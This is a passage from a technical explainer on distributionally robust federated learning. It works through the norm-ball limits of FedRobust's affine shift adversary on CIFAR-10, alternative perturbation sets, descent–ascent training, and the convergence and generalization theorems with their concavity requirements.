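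FLRA has no such restriction. Its best map satisfies $\Lambda - I = \mathbb{E}[gx^\top]/(2\lambda)$, which need not be symmetric. The squared Frobenius norm of $A$ is the sum of the squared norms of its symmetric part, $(A + A^\top)/2$, and its antisymmetric part, $(A - A^\top)/2$. When $A$ is small, the antisymmetric part acts as a rotation, and FLRA penalizes it at the same rate as a stretch.

Restricting $\Lambda$ to symmetric matrices would remove the rotations but also weaken the adversary. The result on cyclical monotonicity applies to an adversary that can move each label's examples separately. A shared affine map can't do that, so the matrix that causes a given loss with the smallest norm penalty may be asymmetric. For example, in the linear model with two inputs of variances 1 and 0.25 and least-squares weights (2, 2), a matrix limit of $\epsilon_1 = 0.25$ lets the adversary raise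 the loss by 0.50 by adding some of the first input to both coordinates. The best symmetric matrix within the same limit raises it by only 0.39.

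## Which changes fit inside the norm ball, and how the set can be reshaped

In CIFAR-10 tests, Reisizadeh and colleagues varied one of the adversary's two hard limits while holding the other fixed, at either $\|\Lambda - I\|_F \le 0.4$ or $\|\delta\| \le 1$. Together, these two fixed limits define a norm ball, and we can check with simple arithmetic which distortions fall inside it.

A CIFAR-10 image has $d = 3{,}072$ values, and the norm of a uniform distortion grows with $\sqrt{d}$, which is 55.4 here. Multiplying every value by $1 + a$ sets all 3,072 diagonal entries of $\Lambda - I$ to $a$, so the norm is $55.4\,|a|$ and $|a|$ can be at most 0.7%. The experiments scale pixels from −1 to 1, so each of the 255 grey steps is 0.0078, and this change moves even a white pixel by less than one step. Adding $\beta$ to every value gives an offset of length $55.4\,|\beta|$, so $|\beta|$ can be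 at most 0.018, or about two steps.

Blurs and translations apply the same filter $f$ at every pixel. If $e$ is the filter that leaves the picture alone, every row of $\Lambda - I$ contains the entries of $f - e$, so apart from edge effects the norm is $55.4\,\|f - e\|$. A common 3 × 3 blur gives weight 1/4 to the pixel itself, 1/8 to each of its four nearest neighbours and 1/16 to each corner. Then

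$$\|f - e\|^2 = \left(\tfrac34\right)^2 + 4\left(\tfrac18\right)^2 + 4\left(\tfrac1{16}\right)^2 = 0.641,$$

and the norm is 44.4, or 111 times the limit. A translation by one pixel moves a weight of 1 to a neighbour, so $\|f - e\| = \sqrt2$ and the norm is about 78.

| Change | Norm | Largest version inside the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast of the whole picture, by a | 55.4 a | 0.7% |
| Gain of one colour, by a | 32 a | 1.25% |
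| Brightness of the whole picture, by β | 55.4 β | 0.018, about two grey levels |
| 3 × 3 blur | 44.4 | 0.9% of the blurred picture mixed into the original |
| Translation by one pixel | 78 | 0.5% of the moved picture mixed into the original |
| Contrast of a 4 × 4 patch, by a | 6.9 a | 5.8% |
| Stretch of one direction, by a (rank one) | a | 40% |
| Rotation by θ within one plane of the input space | √(4 − 4 cos θ) | 16° |
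| Offset of a single pixel value, by β | β | 1, from mid-grey to white |

The distortions that motivated the method, listed in the upper half of the table, are invisible at these limits. The changes that are noticeable and still fit inside the norm ball are concentrated on a few pixels or directions.

### Frobenius norm and spectral norm

The squared Frobenius norm sums the squared changes in all directions, whereas the spectral norm is the largest change in any one direction. If a map alters $k$ perpendicular directions by a fraction $a$ each, its distance from the identity is $a$ in spectral norm and $\sqrt{k}\,a$ in Frobenius norm. With a Frobenius limit of 0.4, the adversary can alter one direction by 40% or all 3,072 directions by 0.7% each.

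The two norms differ widely for the matrices used to distort the training data in the same experiments. Reisizadeh and colleagues distorted each device's pictures with a random matrix whose entries had variance $0.01^2/d$. Its Frobenius norm is about 0.55, which is outside the ball used for testing, but its spectral norm is only about 0.02, and it moves a typical picture by 1% of the picture's length.

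An adversary inside the ball can move pictures much further by choosing which direction to stretch. By the previous section's estimates for CIFAR-10, a typical picture has length 28, and the direction in which pictures vary most has an eigenvalue of about 225. Stretching that direction by 40% moves pictures by 6.0 on average (root mean square), compared with 0.20 for the largest contrast change. That direction is roughly overall brightness, so the stretch raises a picture's mean value from 0.3 to 0.42, for example. The ball therefore includes a map that exaggerates the brightness differences between pictures by 40%, even though it excludes an offset that brightens every picture by three grey levels.

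Training can also cover some changes outside the ball. A linear classifier with $k$ outputs depends on at most $k$ directions of the input, so a contrast change of $a$ in those directions alone affects it as much as the same change to the whole picture, but has a norm of only $\sqrt{k}\,a$. For ten outputs, the worst case over the ball therefore covers contrast changes of up to $0.4/\sqrt{10}$, or 12.6%. The same argument applies to a network whose first layer has $k$ units, but the norm is not reduced for a convolutional first layer that passes on all 3,072 directions.

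Enlarging the ball is a poor remedy. A 20% contrast change has a norm of 11.1, while completely erasing one direction has a norm of 1, so a ball that contains the contrast change also contains maps that erase any 122 directions the adversary chooses. A ten-class linear classifier's answer depends on nine differences between its outputs, so a map with a norm of 3 is enough to make that answer the same for every picture.

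The meta-reviewer of Reisizadeh and colleagues' paper called the restriction to affine maps a key weakness. By this arithmetic, the shape of the set within the affine class matters at least as much. A spectral limit of 0.4 would allow contrast changes of 40%, but also simultaneous rotations by 23° in 1,536 separate planes. The alternatives below restrict the directions of the map as well as its size.

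### Offsets only, or a diagonal matrix

A reviewer of Reisizadeh and colleagues' paper asked what would happen if the adversary used only the offsets, without the matrix. The reviewer expected this to be considerably easier and to improve on existing methods already. Using only offsets reduces the adversary's choice from 9.4 million numbers per source to 3,072, but it excludes changes in contrast and white balance.

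The reviewer's other suggestion, a diagonal matrix, allows these changes again. It gives each pixel value its own gain, so it also covers the darkening towards the corners that many lenses cause. It excludes blur, translations and every other change that mixes pixels.

Making the matrix diagonal does not remove the factor of 55.4, so the Frobenius limit still allows a uniform contrast change of at most 0.7%. Limiting each gain separately, say to a 20% change, removes the factor. To first order, the adversary then moves every gain by the full 20%, up or down according to the sign of $\mathbb{E}[g_a x_a]$, the average product of the loss gradient and the pixel value at position $a$. Neighbouring pixels can get opposite signs, so the worst gains may look like speckle. Lenses darken images smoothly, so even this set is much wider than the faults it represents.

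### Weighting the norm by the data

Another option is to measure a map by how far it moves the data. With $A = \Lambda - I$ and $S = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$ as before, the weighted norm is

$$\|A\|_S^2 = \mathbb{E}\|Ax\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}(A S A^\top).$$

This quantity bounds the transport cost in Theorem 4. If the limit is 6.0, which is the movement the Frobenius ball already allows along the brightness direction, the largest contrast change rises from 0.7% to $6.0/28$, or 21%.

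The drawback is that the adversary can make large changes along directions in which pictures barely vary. Along a direction with variance 0.01, the same limit allows it to multiply the input by 61. If the model relies on such a direction, the adversary will use it. Adding 0.1 to every variance in the weighting reduces the factor to 19 and still allows contrast changes of 18%.

The weighting can also come from labelled comparisons. *Data-driven Optimal Cost Selection for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2017) learns a Mahalanobis distance, which gives different directions different weights, by making the total distance between pairs of examples that belong together small while keeping other pairs well apart. This distance serves as the transport cost in DRO, so the adversary can move examples farther along directions in which members of a pair differ. If the pairs were photographs of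 the same scene from two cameras, these would be the directions in which the cameras differ. But someone would have to collect such pairs, and they would represent only the cameras used.

### A few named parameters

The most direct repair is to let the adversary choose only the settings that are expected to vary. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) writes a contrast change as $k\,i + q$, where $i$ is the pixel value and each colour channel has its own gain $k$ and offset $q$. That makes six numbers for a colour picture. The paper fits them by least squares to a clean image $i$ and an attacked image $i'$:

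$$k = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(i, i')}{\operatorname{Var}(i)}, \qquad q = \mathbb{E}[i'] - k\,\mathbb{E}[i].$$

This replaces an arbitrary attack with the closest contrast change. The same formulas could also help set the limits. If we apply them to photographs of the same scene from two phones, they give the gain and offset between the phones in units a camera engineer can judge.

Linear regression shows how much the shape of the set affects the trained model. There, a limit on the offset's length gave the ridge term $\epsilon_2^2\|w\|^2$, which shrinks all weights. Suppose instead that the offset must be uniform, with the same $\beta$ at every pixel and $|\beta| \le 0.1$. If the residuals average zero, the worst case adds

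$$0.01\,\Big(\sum_a w_a\Big)^2.$$

This term pushes the sum of the weights towards zero without penalizing their size. When the sum is zero, a uniform change in brightness doesn't affect the output. A model that subtracts one pixel from another, with weights 1 and −1, therefore incurs no penalty. A norm ball needs a radius of 5.5 to include the same uniform offset, and its ridge term for this model would be 61, even though brightness changes don't affect the model's output.

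With only six numbers to set, the adversary could try all 729 combinations of three values each and avoid the risk of a poor local maximum. But the model learns little from such training if batch normalization cancels the adversary's uniform changes.

Named parameters also allow changes that no matrix can represent. *Boosting Illuminant Estimation in Deep Color Constancy through Enhancing Brightness Robustness* (2025) lets the adversary choose the parameters of a brightness curve, then mixes the altered image with the clean one to keep the model from overfitting to the attack. *AdvST* (2023) chains several standard image augmentations and searches for their worst-case parameters. It proves that this is also a form of DRO and reports the best average results on three benchmarks for generalizing from a single training domain to others.

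*Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (2018) applied the idea before the work on affine shift, using an adversary that changes the lighting of a rendered scene. The experiment added 100 images of oranges under adversarial lighting to CIFAR-100, about 0.17% of the training set, and updated them every epoch. Small lighting changes fooled the model early in training, but the adversary needed larger ones later.

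### Choosing directions from a dictionary

If nobody knows which few parameters matter, an algorithm can choose them from a long list. Chumpitaz-Flores, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Which Directions Matter?*, start from a dictionary of $N$ candidate directions $d_1, \dots, d_N$ and keep a subset $K$ of them. The adversary may combine the directions in $K$ with nonnegative weights that sum to at most $r$. If the loss is affine in the perturbation, with slope $s$, the most it can gain is

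$$r\,\max\Big(0,\; \max_{i \in K}\, \langle d_i, s\rangle\Big),$$

so it puts all the weight on the single worst direction. The loss of a network is affine in the map only to first order, where the role of $s$ falls to $\mathbb{E}[g x^\top]$ for the matrix and $\mathbb{E}[g]$ for the offset.

Suppose the dictionary for the earlier two-pixel classifier, which outputs the left pixel minus the right one, contains a contrast reduction of 20%, a brightness offset of 0.1, and a blur in which the pixels exchange 20% of their light. The data are the picture (0.4, 0.2) and its mirror image, and $r = 1$. The contrast reduction adds 0.04 to the loss, the offset adds nothing, and the blur adds 0.08. A subset without the blur therefore understates the worst case by 0.04. Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues call this difference the deficit. Replacing the full dictionary with the subset lowers the optimal worst-case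 value by at most $r$ times the deficit at the solution of the reduced problem.

Finding the best subset of a given size is NP-hard. At each step, a greedy method adds the direction that most improves the average gain over a set of test slopes. It reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible average. Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless P = NP.

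The greedy method did much better in practice. They trained linear classifiers on features from a fixed convolutional network, using pairs of classes from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and built the dictionaries from adversarial perturbations. To reach 99% of the full dictionary's coverage, the greedy method needed 10 of the 2,000 directions in one dictionary and 30 of the 15,000 in another. Random selection did not reach that level with 50 directions.

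They also tested a weighted norm of the kind described above by fitting a Mahalanobis ellipse to two-dimensional perturbations that included large but irrelevant decoys. The decoys widened the ellipse and could make it too conservative in the direction that mattered, while a few well-chosen directions matched that one closely.

The method cannot find a direction that is missing from the dictionary, and Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues say that the resulting set is too optimistic in that case. For affine shift, the main decision is therefore what to put in the dictionary. A dictionary protects against the kinds of shift it was assembled from, such as adversarial perturbations of a model or known camera faults.

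### Low-rank perturbations and the excluded risk

Any restriction of the adversary can lower the worst-case loss, and Zhu, Wu and Xie (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Risk Evaluation with Low-Rank Perturbations*, work out by how much. They treat an input as a matrix $X$ with $m_1$ rows and $m_2$ columns, such as the two axes of an image, and let the adversary move it to

$$X + U C V^\top.$$

The $r$ columns of $U$ are patterns along the vertical axis, the $s$ columns of $V$ are patterns along the horizontal axis, and the $r \times s$ matrix $C$ gives the weight of each vertical-horizontal pair. All examples share $U$ and $V$, but $C$ can differ between examples, so this adversary's flexibility is between that of the shared adversary and the per-example one.

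A uniform brightness offset needs only one constant pattern along each axis. A change that grows from left to right needs one more horizontal pattern. Contrast fits this form poorly because changing it shifts each picture by a multiple of itself. The shared patterns would have to reproduce every picture in the collection, which for varied photographs takes the whole space.

Zhu and colleagues limit the movement $Z = UCV^\top$ in one of two ways. The Wasserstein budget requires $\mathbb{E}\|Z\|_F^2 \le \rho^2$, which treats all directions alike. The moment budget requires the second-moment matrix of the movement's entries, $\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{vec}(Z)\operatorname{vec}(Z)^\top]$, to stay below a chosen matrix $B$. The choice of $B$ can reflect, for instance, that neighbouring pixels tend to change together. Their method keeps the model fixed, so it stress-tests a finished model rather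 than training one.

The excluded risk is the unrestricted worst-case loss minus the worst-case loss with the patterns $U$ and $V$. Under the Wasserstein budget, let $Z_i^*$ be the unrestricted adversary's best move for example $i$, and let $a$ be the root mean square size of the parts of these moves that $U$ and $V$ can express. Zhu and colleagues prove that

$$(2\lambda_* - L)\,\rho\,(\rho - a) \;\le\; \text{excluded risk} \;\le\; (2\lambda_* + L)\,\rho\,(\rho - a),$$

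where $L$ bounds the curvature of the loss and $\lambda_*$ is the multiplier that matches the budget, which must exceed $L/2$. This holds for small enough budgets. The restriction loses nothing exactly when $U$ and $V$ can express every $Z_i^*$. For a loss that is linear in the input, $L$ is zero and the two bounds coincide. If the patterns then capture 64% of the squared movement, $a$ is $0.8\rho$, and the restriction loses 20% of the adversary's gain.

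Suppose the loss depends on only a few features of the movement, and let the columns of $S_0$ be their directions. Under the moment budget, the patterns are sufficient if they contain $BS_0$, rather than $S_0$ as one might expect. For strongly convex losses, this condition is also necessary.

Two pixels are enough to see why. Let the loss depend only on the first, and let

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

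An adversary that changes only the first pixel can reach a mean-square change of 0.75 in that pixel, because $B$ penalizes a change in one pixel that its neighbour doesn't share. If it changes both pixels in proportion to (1, 0.5), the first column of $B$, it can reach 1. The second pixel has no effect on the loss, but changing it too allows a larger change in the first.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on a year of hourly precipitation maps from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. Each map has 80 × 80 cells, and a linear model predicts the average precipitation in 16 blocks six hours ahead. They set both budgets so that the unrestricted worst-case loss was twice the ordinary loss. For the moment budget, they chose a $B$ under which nearby cells change together. The table shows how much of the adversary's gain disappears when each map is reduced from 6,400 numbers to 16, using four patterns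 along each axis.

| Patterns | Wasserstein budget | Moment budget |
|---|---|---|
| Derived from the theorems | 0% | 0% |
| The features that the loss depends on | 0% | 75.6% |
| Principal components of the data | 24.4% | 94.3% |

The principal component result shows that the directions in which data vary most can be poor choices for perturbations. Rainfall varied strongly in directions that hardly affected this forecast under the moment budget. The same could happen with pictures, because a classifier may not be weak in the direction in which they vary most.

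The perfect score of the derived patterns is less surprising because the forecasting model reads only 16 block averages, so the loss could depend on at most 16 numbers. Zhu and colleagues note that, in general, the patterns needed for a lossless restriction can span the entire space. They propose keeping the patterns that capture most of the unrestricted adversary's movement, and prove that the excluded risk stays within a fixed factor of the smallest possible value.

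The smaller set also cut the search time from 67 seconds to 0.13 under the moment budget, and from 0.67 seconds to under a millisecond under the Wasserstein budget. These times don't include constructing the patterns. For a general loss under the Wasserstein budget, that starts with finding the unrestricted adversary's best moves, which is the slow part. The model changes at every training step, so the patterns would have to be updated to match.

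Unlike FLRA's adversary, Zhu and colleagues' algorithm gives an upper bound on the restricted worst case. Gradient ascent on the map gives only a lower bound, because a worse map may exist. The algorithm adds a correction to the loss that is never negative within the budget and makes the problem concave, so the maximum of the corrected loss can't be lower than the restricted worst case. Each step then gives an interval that contains the true value. With squared error, all eight runs narrowed the interval to a millionth of the adversary's gain. With a loss that discounts large errors, a gap remained between the bounds at larger budgets.

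### Charging more for the directions that predict

The sets so far differ in which changes they regard as likely. A cost can also depend on what the prediction uses. Wang, Si and Liu (2026), in *Representation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization*, assume that most of the predictive signal lies in a few linear combinations $\theta_j^\top x$ of the inputs, learned beforehand from other datasets or related tasks. Moving an input from $x$ to $x'$ costs

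$$\|x - x'\|^2 + \sum_j c_j\,\big(\theta_j^\top (x - x')\big)^2,$$

where $c_j$ is a surcharge for changing combination $j$. The adversary is thereby pushed towards the remaining directions, which Wang and colleagues expect to vary more between populations.

For linear regression, the result is the formula from Blanchet and colleagues, $(\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[r^2]} + \rho\|w\|)^2$, with a different norm for the weights. If there is a single $\theta$ of length 1, the squared norm becomes

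$$\|w_\perp\|^2 + \frac{(\theta^\top w)^2}{1 + c},$$

where $w_\perp$ is the part of $w$ perpendicular to $\theta$. With weights (2, 1), $\theta$ along the first input and a surcharge of 3, the norm falls from 2.24 to 1.41. The model can then rely on the first input with less shrinkage. An infinite surcharge removes the penalty in that direction altogether, and with it all protection there.

Wang and colleagues choose the penalties by cross-validation, so an uninformative $\theta$ need not do much harm. They also prove that their confidence regions cover the parameters of future populations more often than standard ones do, under a model in which the representation stays the same and the rest shifts. Camera changes do not fit this assumption well, because a change in contrast rescales every direction, including $\theta$. A large penalty on $\theta$ therefore gives the contrast change a large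 norm again.

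## The training algorithm and its guarantees

The FedRobust algorithm trains on the penalized objective by gradient descent ascent, in which steps on the model lower the loss and steps on the adversary's map raise it. The function $f_i(w, \Lambda_i, \delta_i)$ is the average loss on device $i$ after the map, minus the penalty. Reisizadeh and colleagues describe training as a loop of five steps.

1. The server sends the current model $w$ to every device. Each device also stores its own map $(\Lambda_i, \delta_i)$.
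2. The device draws a batch of examples, passes the inputs through its map, and computes the gradients of $f_i$ with respect to the map and the model.
3. It moves the map uphill: $\Lambda_i \leftarrow \Lambda_i + \eta_2 \nabla_\Lambda f_i$ and $\delta_i \leftarrow \delta_i + \eta_2 \nabla_\delta f_i$.
4. It moves its copy of the model downhill: $w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta_1 \nabla_w f_i$.
5. After $\tau$ rounds of steps 2 to 4, it sends its copy of the model to the server, which averages all the copies.

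The maps never leave the devices, although they influence one another through the averaged model. Keeping them there saves bandwidth and protects privacy, since a map could reveal the device's pictures. By the formula for the best map, $\Lambda - I$ is an average of terms $g x^\top$, so each row is a weighted sum of those pictures. If the batch contains a single picture, every row is a multiple of it.

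### What a step costs

For CIFAR-10, $\Lambda$ has 9.4 million entries and takes up 38 megabytes per device at four bytes per entry. For a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph, it would have 22.7 billion entries and take up 91 gigabytes, far too much for a phone.

The step size in the 2020 experiments makes it possible to save memory in a way the paper doesn't mention. Each step of size $1/(2\lambda)$ replaces the old map with one fitted to the current batch, so for a batch of 50 pictures, $\Lambda - I$ is a sum of only 50 terms $g_j x_j^\top$. The device can store the 50 pictures and their 50 gradients instead of the matrix, and move each picture with the displacement formula derived earlier. That takes 307,200 numbers for CIFAR-10 and 15 million for the larger photograph.

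FedRobust also saves time by not fully solving the adversary's problem. Each gradient requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, so an adversary that takes ten steps per model update requires eleven forward-backward passes in total. The algorithm as written needs only one, because it computes both gradients at the same point. In their experiments, Reisizadeh and colleagues took two ascent steps per descent step, which requires three. Going from eleven passes to three should make training about 3.7 times faster, close to the fourfold speed-up they measured over ten-step adversarial training.

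One or two steps can be enough because the last map is usually close to the best map for the slightly changed model. The one-dimensional regression from the linear section shows this. It has $y = 2x$ plus noise, $\lambda = 16$, and a map that multiplies $x$ by $1 + a$. With $\eta_1 = 0.1$ and $\eta_2 = 1/(2\lambda)$, training from $w = 1$ goes as follows.

| Step | w | a | Best a for this w |
|---|---|---|---|
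| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | −0.067 |
| 1 | 1.20 | −0.063 | −0.066 |
| 2 | 1.36 | −0.066 | −0.061 |
| 3 | 1.50 | −0.062 | −0.055 |

The map lags slightly behind the model, and the two converge to $w = 2$ and $a = 0$. But with $\lambda = 2$, the penalty is weaker than the curvature of the loss, so there is no best map to converge to. If the model is at $w = 2$, each ascent step doubles $a$.

### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

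To prove that descent ascent converges, Reisizadeh and colleagues use a condition named after Boris Polyak and Stanisław Łojasiewicz. A function $g$ with lowest value $g^*$ satisfies it if, for some $\mu > 0$ and all $w$,

$$\|\nabla g(w)\|^2 \ge 2\mu\,\big(g(w) - g^*\big).$$

In words, the slope of $g$ is steep wherever $g$ is far above its minimum, so gradient descent cannot get stuck above the minimum. If $L$ bounds the curvature of $g$, a gradient step of size $1/L$ lowers $g$ by at least $\|\nabla g\|^2/(2L)$, which is at least a fraction $\mu/L$ of the remaining gap between $g$ and its minimum. This rate is called linear convergence. With $\mu/L = 0.1$, the gap falls below 1% of its initial size within 44 steps.

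The condition is weaker than strong convexity. For example, $(w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2$ satisfies it even though its minima form a line. But the condition fails if the gradient is zero anywhere the loss is above its minimum, as happens in neural networks. A linear network with two layers of one weight each, fitted to a single data point with input 1 and label 1, has squared loss $(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2$. At $w_1 = w_2 = 0$ the gradient is zero, but the loss is 1 and its minimum is 0.

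### What Theorems 1 and 2 prove

Let $\Phi(w)$ be the penalized worst-case loss of model $w$, averaged over devices, and $\Phi^*$ its lowest value. Theorem 1 tracks the quantity

$$P_t = \big[\Phi(w_t) - \Phi^*\big] + \tfrac12\big[\Phi(w_t) - f(w_t, \text{maps}_t)\big]$$

in expectation, where $w_t$ is the average of the devices' models after $t$ steps and $f$ the average of the $f_i$. The first bracket measures how far the model is from the best robust model, and the second how far the current maps fall short of the worst ones. The theorem assumes the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition twice: for the model with the maps held fixed (constant $\mu_1$) and for the maps with the model held fixed (constant $\mu_2$). It bounds $P_t$ by a sum of five terms, which the table gives without their numerical factors and smoothness constants. In it, $\eta$ is the larger of the two step sizes.

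| Term | What causes it | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| $(1 - \tfrac12\mu_1\eta_1)^t P_0$ | The starting point | More steps |
| $\eta_1\eta\,(\tau-1)^2\rho^2/\mu_1$ | Devices' models drift apart between averages | Averaging after every step (τ = 1) |
| $\eta_1\eta\,(\tau-1)\,\sigma_w^2/\mu_1$ | Batch noise builds up between averages | Averaging after every step |
| $\eta_1\sigma_w^2/(\mu_1 n)$ | Batch noise in the model's gradients | Full gradients; more devices reduce it |
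| $(\eta_2^2/\eta_1)\,\sigma_\psi^2/\mu_1$ | Batch noise in the maps' gradients | Full gradients |

Only the first term shrinks with $t$, so training converges linearly to a neighbourhood of the minimax point whose size is set by the other four terms. The drift constant is $\rho^2 = 3\rho_f^2 + 6L_{12}^2R^2$. Here $\rho_f^2$ is the non-iid degree, introduced earlier, which measures how much the devices' gradients disagree. $L_{12}$ is the rate at which the model's gradient changes with the map, and $R^2 = \epsilon_1^2 + \epsilon_2^2$ combines the limits on the map. Stronger adversaries therefore pull the devices' models further apart, which makes infrequent averaging more harmful than in ordinary federated learning.

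The step sizes need some care because the last term depends on $\eta_2^2/\eta_1$. Reisizadeh and colleagues updated the network with Adam, which rescales each weight's step, so their step size has no exact counterpart in the theorem. If we take $\eta_1$ to be their Adam setting of $10^{-4}$, the ratio is 1 at $\lambda = 50$ and 250,000 at $\lambda = 0.1$. Adding devices does not reduce the last term, because each device fits its map to its own batches.

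Theorem 2 drops the condition on the model but keeps the one on the maps, so it is the relevant theorem for neural networks. It bounds the average of $\|\nabla\Phi(w_t)\|^2$ over $T$ steps by terms that shrink like $1/(\eta_1 T)$ plus the same kinds of noise and drift terms as before. At least one model reached during training is therefore nearly stationary, meaning that small changes to it hardly alter the worst-case loss, though that loss may still be high. If both step sizes shrink like $1/\sqrt{T}$, the bound does too, and halving the resulting bound on the gradient norm takes 16 times as many steps.

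Both theorems require the model to be updated slowly relative to the maps. In Theorem 2, the ratio $\eta_1/\eta_2$ may be at most $\mu_2^2 n^2/(8L_{12}^2)$, so training is very slow when $\mu_2$ is small. Both theorems also assume that the gradients of $f_i$ change at a bounded rate. Even the regression example violates this assumption over the whole space, because $(w(1+a) - 2)^2$ is a polynomial of degree four. The assumption therefore implicitly requires the weights and maps to stay bounded.

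The limits $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ also appear in both theorems, although FedRobust has no step that enforces them. Suppose the loss changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance in the input, and every input has norm at most $B$. Then $\mathbb{E}[g x^\top]$ has norm at most $KB$. If the map starts at the identity and is updated with step size $\eta_2 \le 1/(2\lambda)$, it stays within $KB/(2\lambda)$ of the identity, because at that distance the penalty's gradient is at least as large as the loss's. The offset likewise stays within $K/(2\lambda)$. The theorems therefore hold with these values as the limits, provided $K$ is finite.

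### The generalization bound

Theorems 1 and 2 concern the training loss. Theorem 3 bounds the error on new examples. It counts a prediction as wrong at margin $\gamma$ if the score of the true class exceeds the highest other score by at most $\gamma$. With high probability, the error rate on new examples under each device's worst-case map is at most the training error at margin $\gamma$ plus a term of order

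$$\frac{1}{\gamma\sqrt{m}} \cdot \frac{\lambda}{\lambda - (1+B)\,C} \cdot B\,D\,\sqrt{k \log(Dk)}\;\prod_i \|w_i\|_\sigma \sum_i \frac{\|w_i\|_F^2}{\|w_i\|_\sigma^2},$$

and a smaller one that grows only logarithmically with the number of devices. Here $m$ is the number of examples per device, $D$ the number of layers, $k$ their width, $w_i$ the weight matrix of layer $i$ and $\|\cdot\|_\sigma$ the spectral norm. The constant $C$ bounds how fast the gradient of the loss can change with the input.

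The proof treats each device separately and then combines the results, so the bound depends on $m$, the number of examples per device, rather than on the total number of examples. With ten devices of 5,000 examples each, the bound is about three times looser than one based on all 50,000. The theorem covers new pictures from the ten phones used in training but not pictures from an eleventh, although handling unseen phones was the original motivation.

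As $\lambda$ grows, the middle factor approaches 1, because a heavily penalized adversary barely moves the data. As $\lambda$ falls towards $(1+B)C$, the factor grows without limit. The theorem states only that $\lambda$ must exceed $C$ by some margin, but its proof needs $\lambda > (1+B)C$. Even this seems too weak, because changing $\Lambda$ by a matrix of norm 1 moves an input by up to $B$ and changes $g$ by up to $CB$, so it changes $g x^\top$ by up to $CB^2$, where the appendix has $CB$.

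The requirement is severe for pictures. The appendix takes

$$C = \Big(\prod_i \|w_i\|_\sigma\Big)\sum_i \prod_{j \le i}\|w_j\|_\sigma,$$

which is 5 for a five-layer network whose layers all have spectral norm 1. For 3,072 pixel values between −1 and 1, the bound on the length of an input is $B = 55.4$. Then $\lambda$ must exceed 282, while the largest value in the experiments was 50. If every layer has spectral norm 2, $C$ is 1,984 and $\lambda$ must exceed 110,000.

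### Where the concavity condition comes from

The proof of Theorem 3 requires a large $\lambda$ to make the adversary's problem concave. A strictly concave problem has only one peak, which gradient ascent will find. Strong concavity, where the curvature stays below some negative number, also implies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition for the maps in Theorems 1 and 2. Those theorems would also hold if the condition were met another way, but Reisizadeh and colleagues don't give one for neural networks.

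The idea goes back to the per-example method of Sinha and colleagues, which draws an example $x$ and runs gradient ascent on the loss at $z$ minus $\lambda\|z - x\|^2$, starting from $z = x$. It then updates the model using the gradient at the resulting $z$. If $L$ is the greatest curvature of the loss as a function of the input, the penalized loss has curvature at most $L - 2\lambda$, so it is strongly concave when $\lambda > L/2$. The worst-case example is then unique, and by Danskin's theorem, the gradient of the model's loss at that example is also the gradient of the worst-case loss, so the algorithm doesn't have to compute how the worst-case example shifts when the model changes.

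Sinha and colleagues proved that this algorithm finds a nearly stationary model at the same rate as ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Stopping the ascent early adds a constant error, which grows as $\lambda$ approaches $L/2$. They used 15 ascent steps per example, and training took five to ten times as long as ordinary training.

The condition also requires a smooth network. A ReLU unit has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1, and $\max(0, z) - \lambda z^2$ is not concave around that point for any $\lambda$. Theorem 3 requires smooth units for the same reason. Sinha and colleagues trained the same small network on two-dimensional data arranged in rings, with ReLU units and with exponential linear units, which have no kink. Only the smooth network learned a boundary with the symmetry of the rings. Reisizadeh and colleagues also tried ReLU units and still saw satisfactory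 generalization, although Theorem 3 does not apply to ReLU networks.

For an affine map shared by a whole device, the penalty applies to the map instead of the displacement. A map at distance 1 from the identity moves the inputs by a mean square of up to $s$, the largest eigenvalue of $\mathbb{E}[\tilde x \tilde x^\top]$. The average loss therefore has curvature at most $sL$ in the map, and the problem is certain to be concave if

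$$\lambda > \frac{sL}{2}.$$

By the earlier estimate, $s$ is about 226 for CIFAR-10, so $\lambda$ must exceed about $113\,L$. In the regression example, where $s = 1$ and $L = 2w^2$, the condition becomes $\lambda > w^2$. When $w = 2$, it holds at $\lambda = 16$ and fails at $\lambda = 2$.

### A concave adversary is a weak one

A $\lambda$ that satisfies this condition also limits what the adversary can do. From the equations for the best map, the root mean square displacement of the inputs is at most $sK/(2\lambda)$. Inserting $\lambda > sL/2$ gives

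$$\text{displacement} < \frac{K}{L}.$$

The same limit holds for the per-example adversary. If the steepest slope of the loss is 1 and its greatest curvature is 5, a provably concave adversary moves pictures by less than 0.2 on average, while a typical picture has a length of 28.

With one map for all data and a fully connected first layer, strict concavity at a global minimum of the ordinary loss is enough for the earlier result that worst-case training can return the ordinary model. In linear regression with one map, $\lambda$ is large enough for concavity at the least-squares solution exactly when that solution also minimizes the worst-case loss. With several sources, the penalty on disagreement between them remains, but it shrinks like $1/\lambda$.

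Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues argue that this conflict undermines Sinha and colleagues' approach for deep networks in general. Even $K$ is NP-hard to compute exactly, and the upper bounds near $10^6$ for AlexNet apply only to $K$. Bounds on $L$ involve second derivatives and are usually harder to obtain. If $L$ were also $10^6$, the per-example condition would require $\lambda > 500{,}000$, which is 10,000 times the largest value that Reisizadeh and colleagues tried. The condition for the shared map would require a $\lambda$ of about 113 million. At such values, worst-case training is practically the same as ordinary training.

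But these are upper bounds, and the true constants may be far smaller. Sinha and colleagues checked concavity directly for a network with smooth units trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. With $\lambda$ at about 0.37, the penalized loss was strongly concave for 98% of the training examples. That result is for a small adversary and an easy dataset. For smaller penalties, they describe their method as a heuristic, like its competitors, and it did worse than them against strong attacks.

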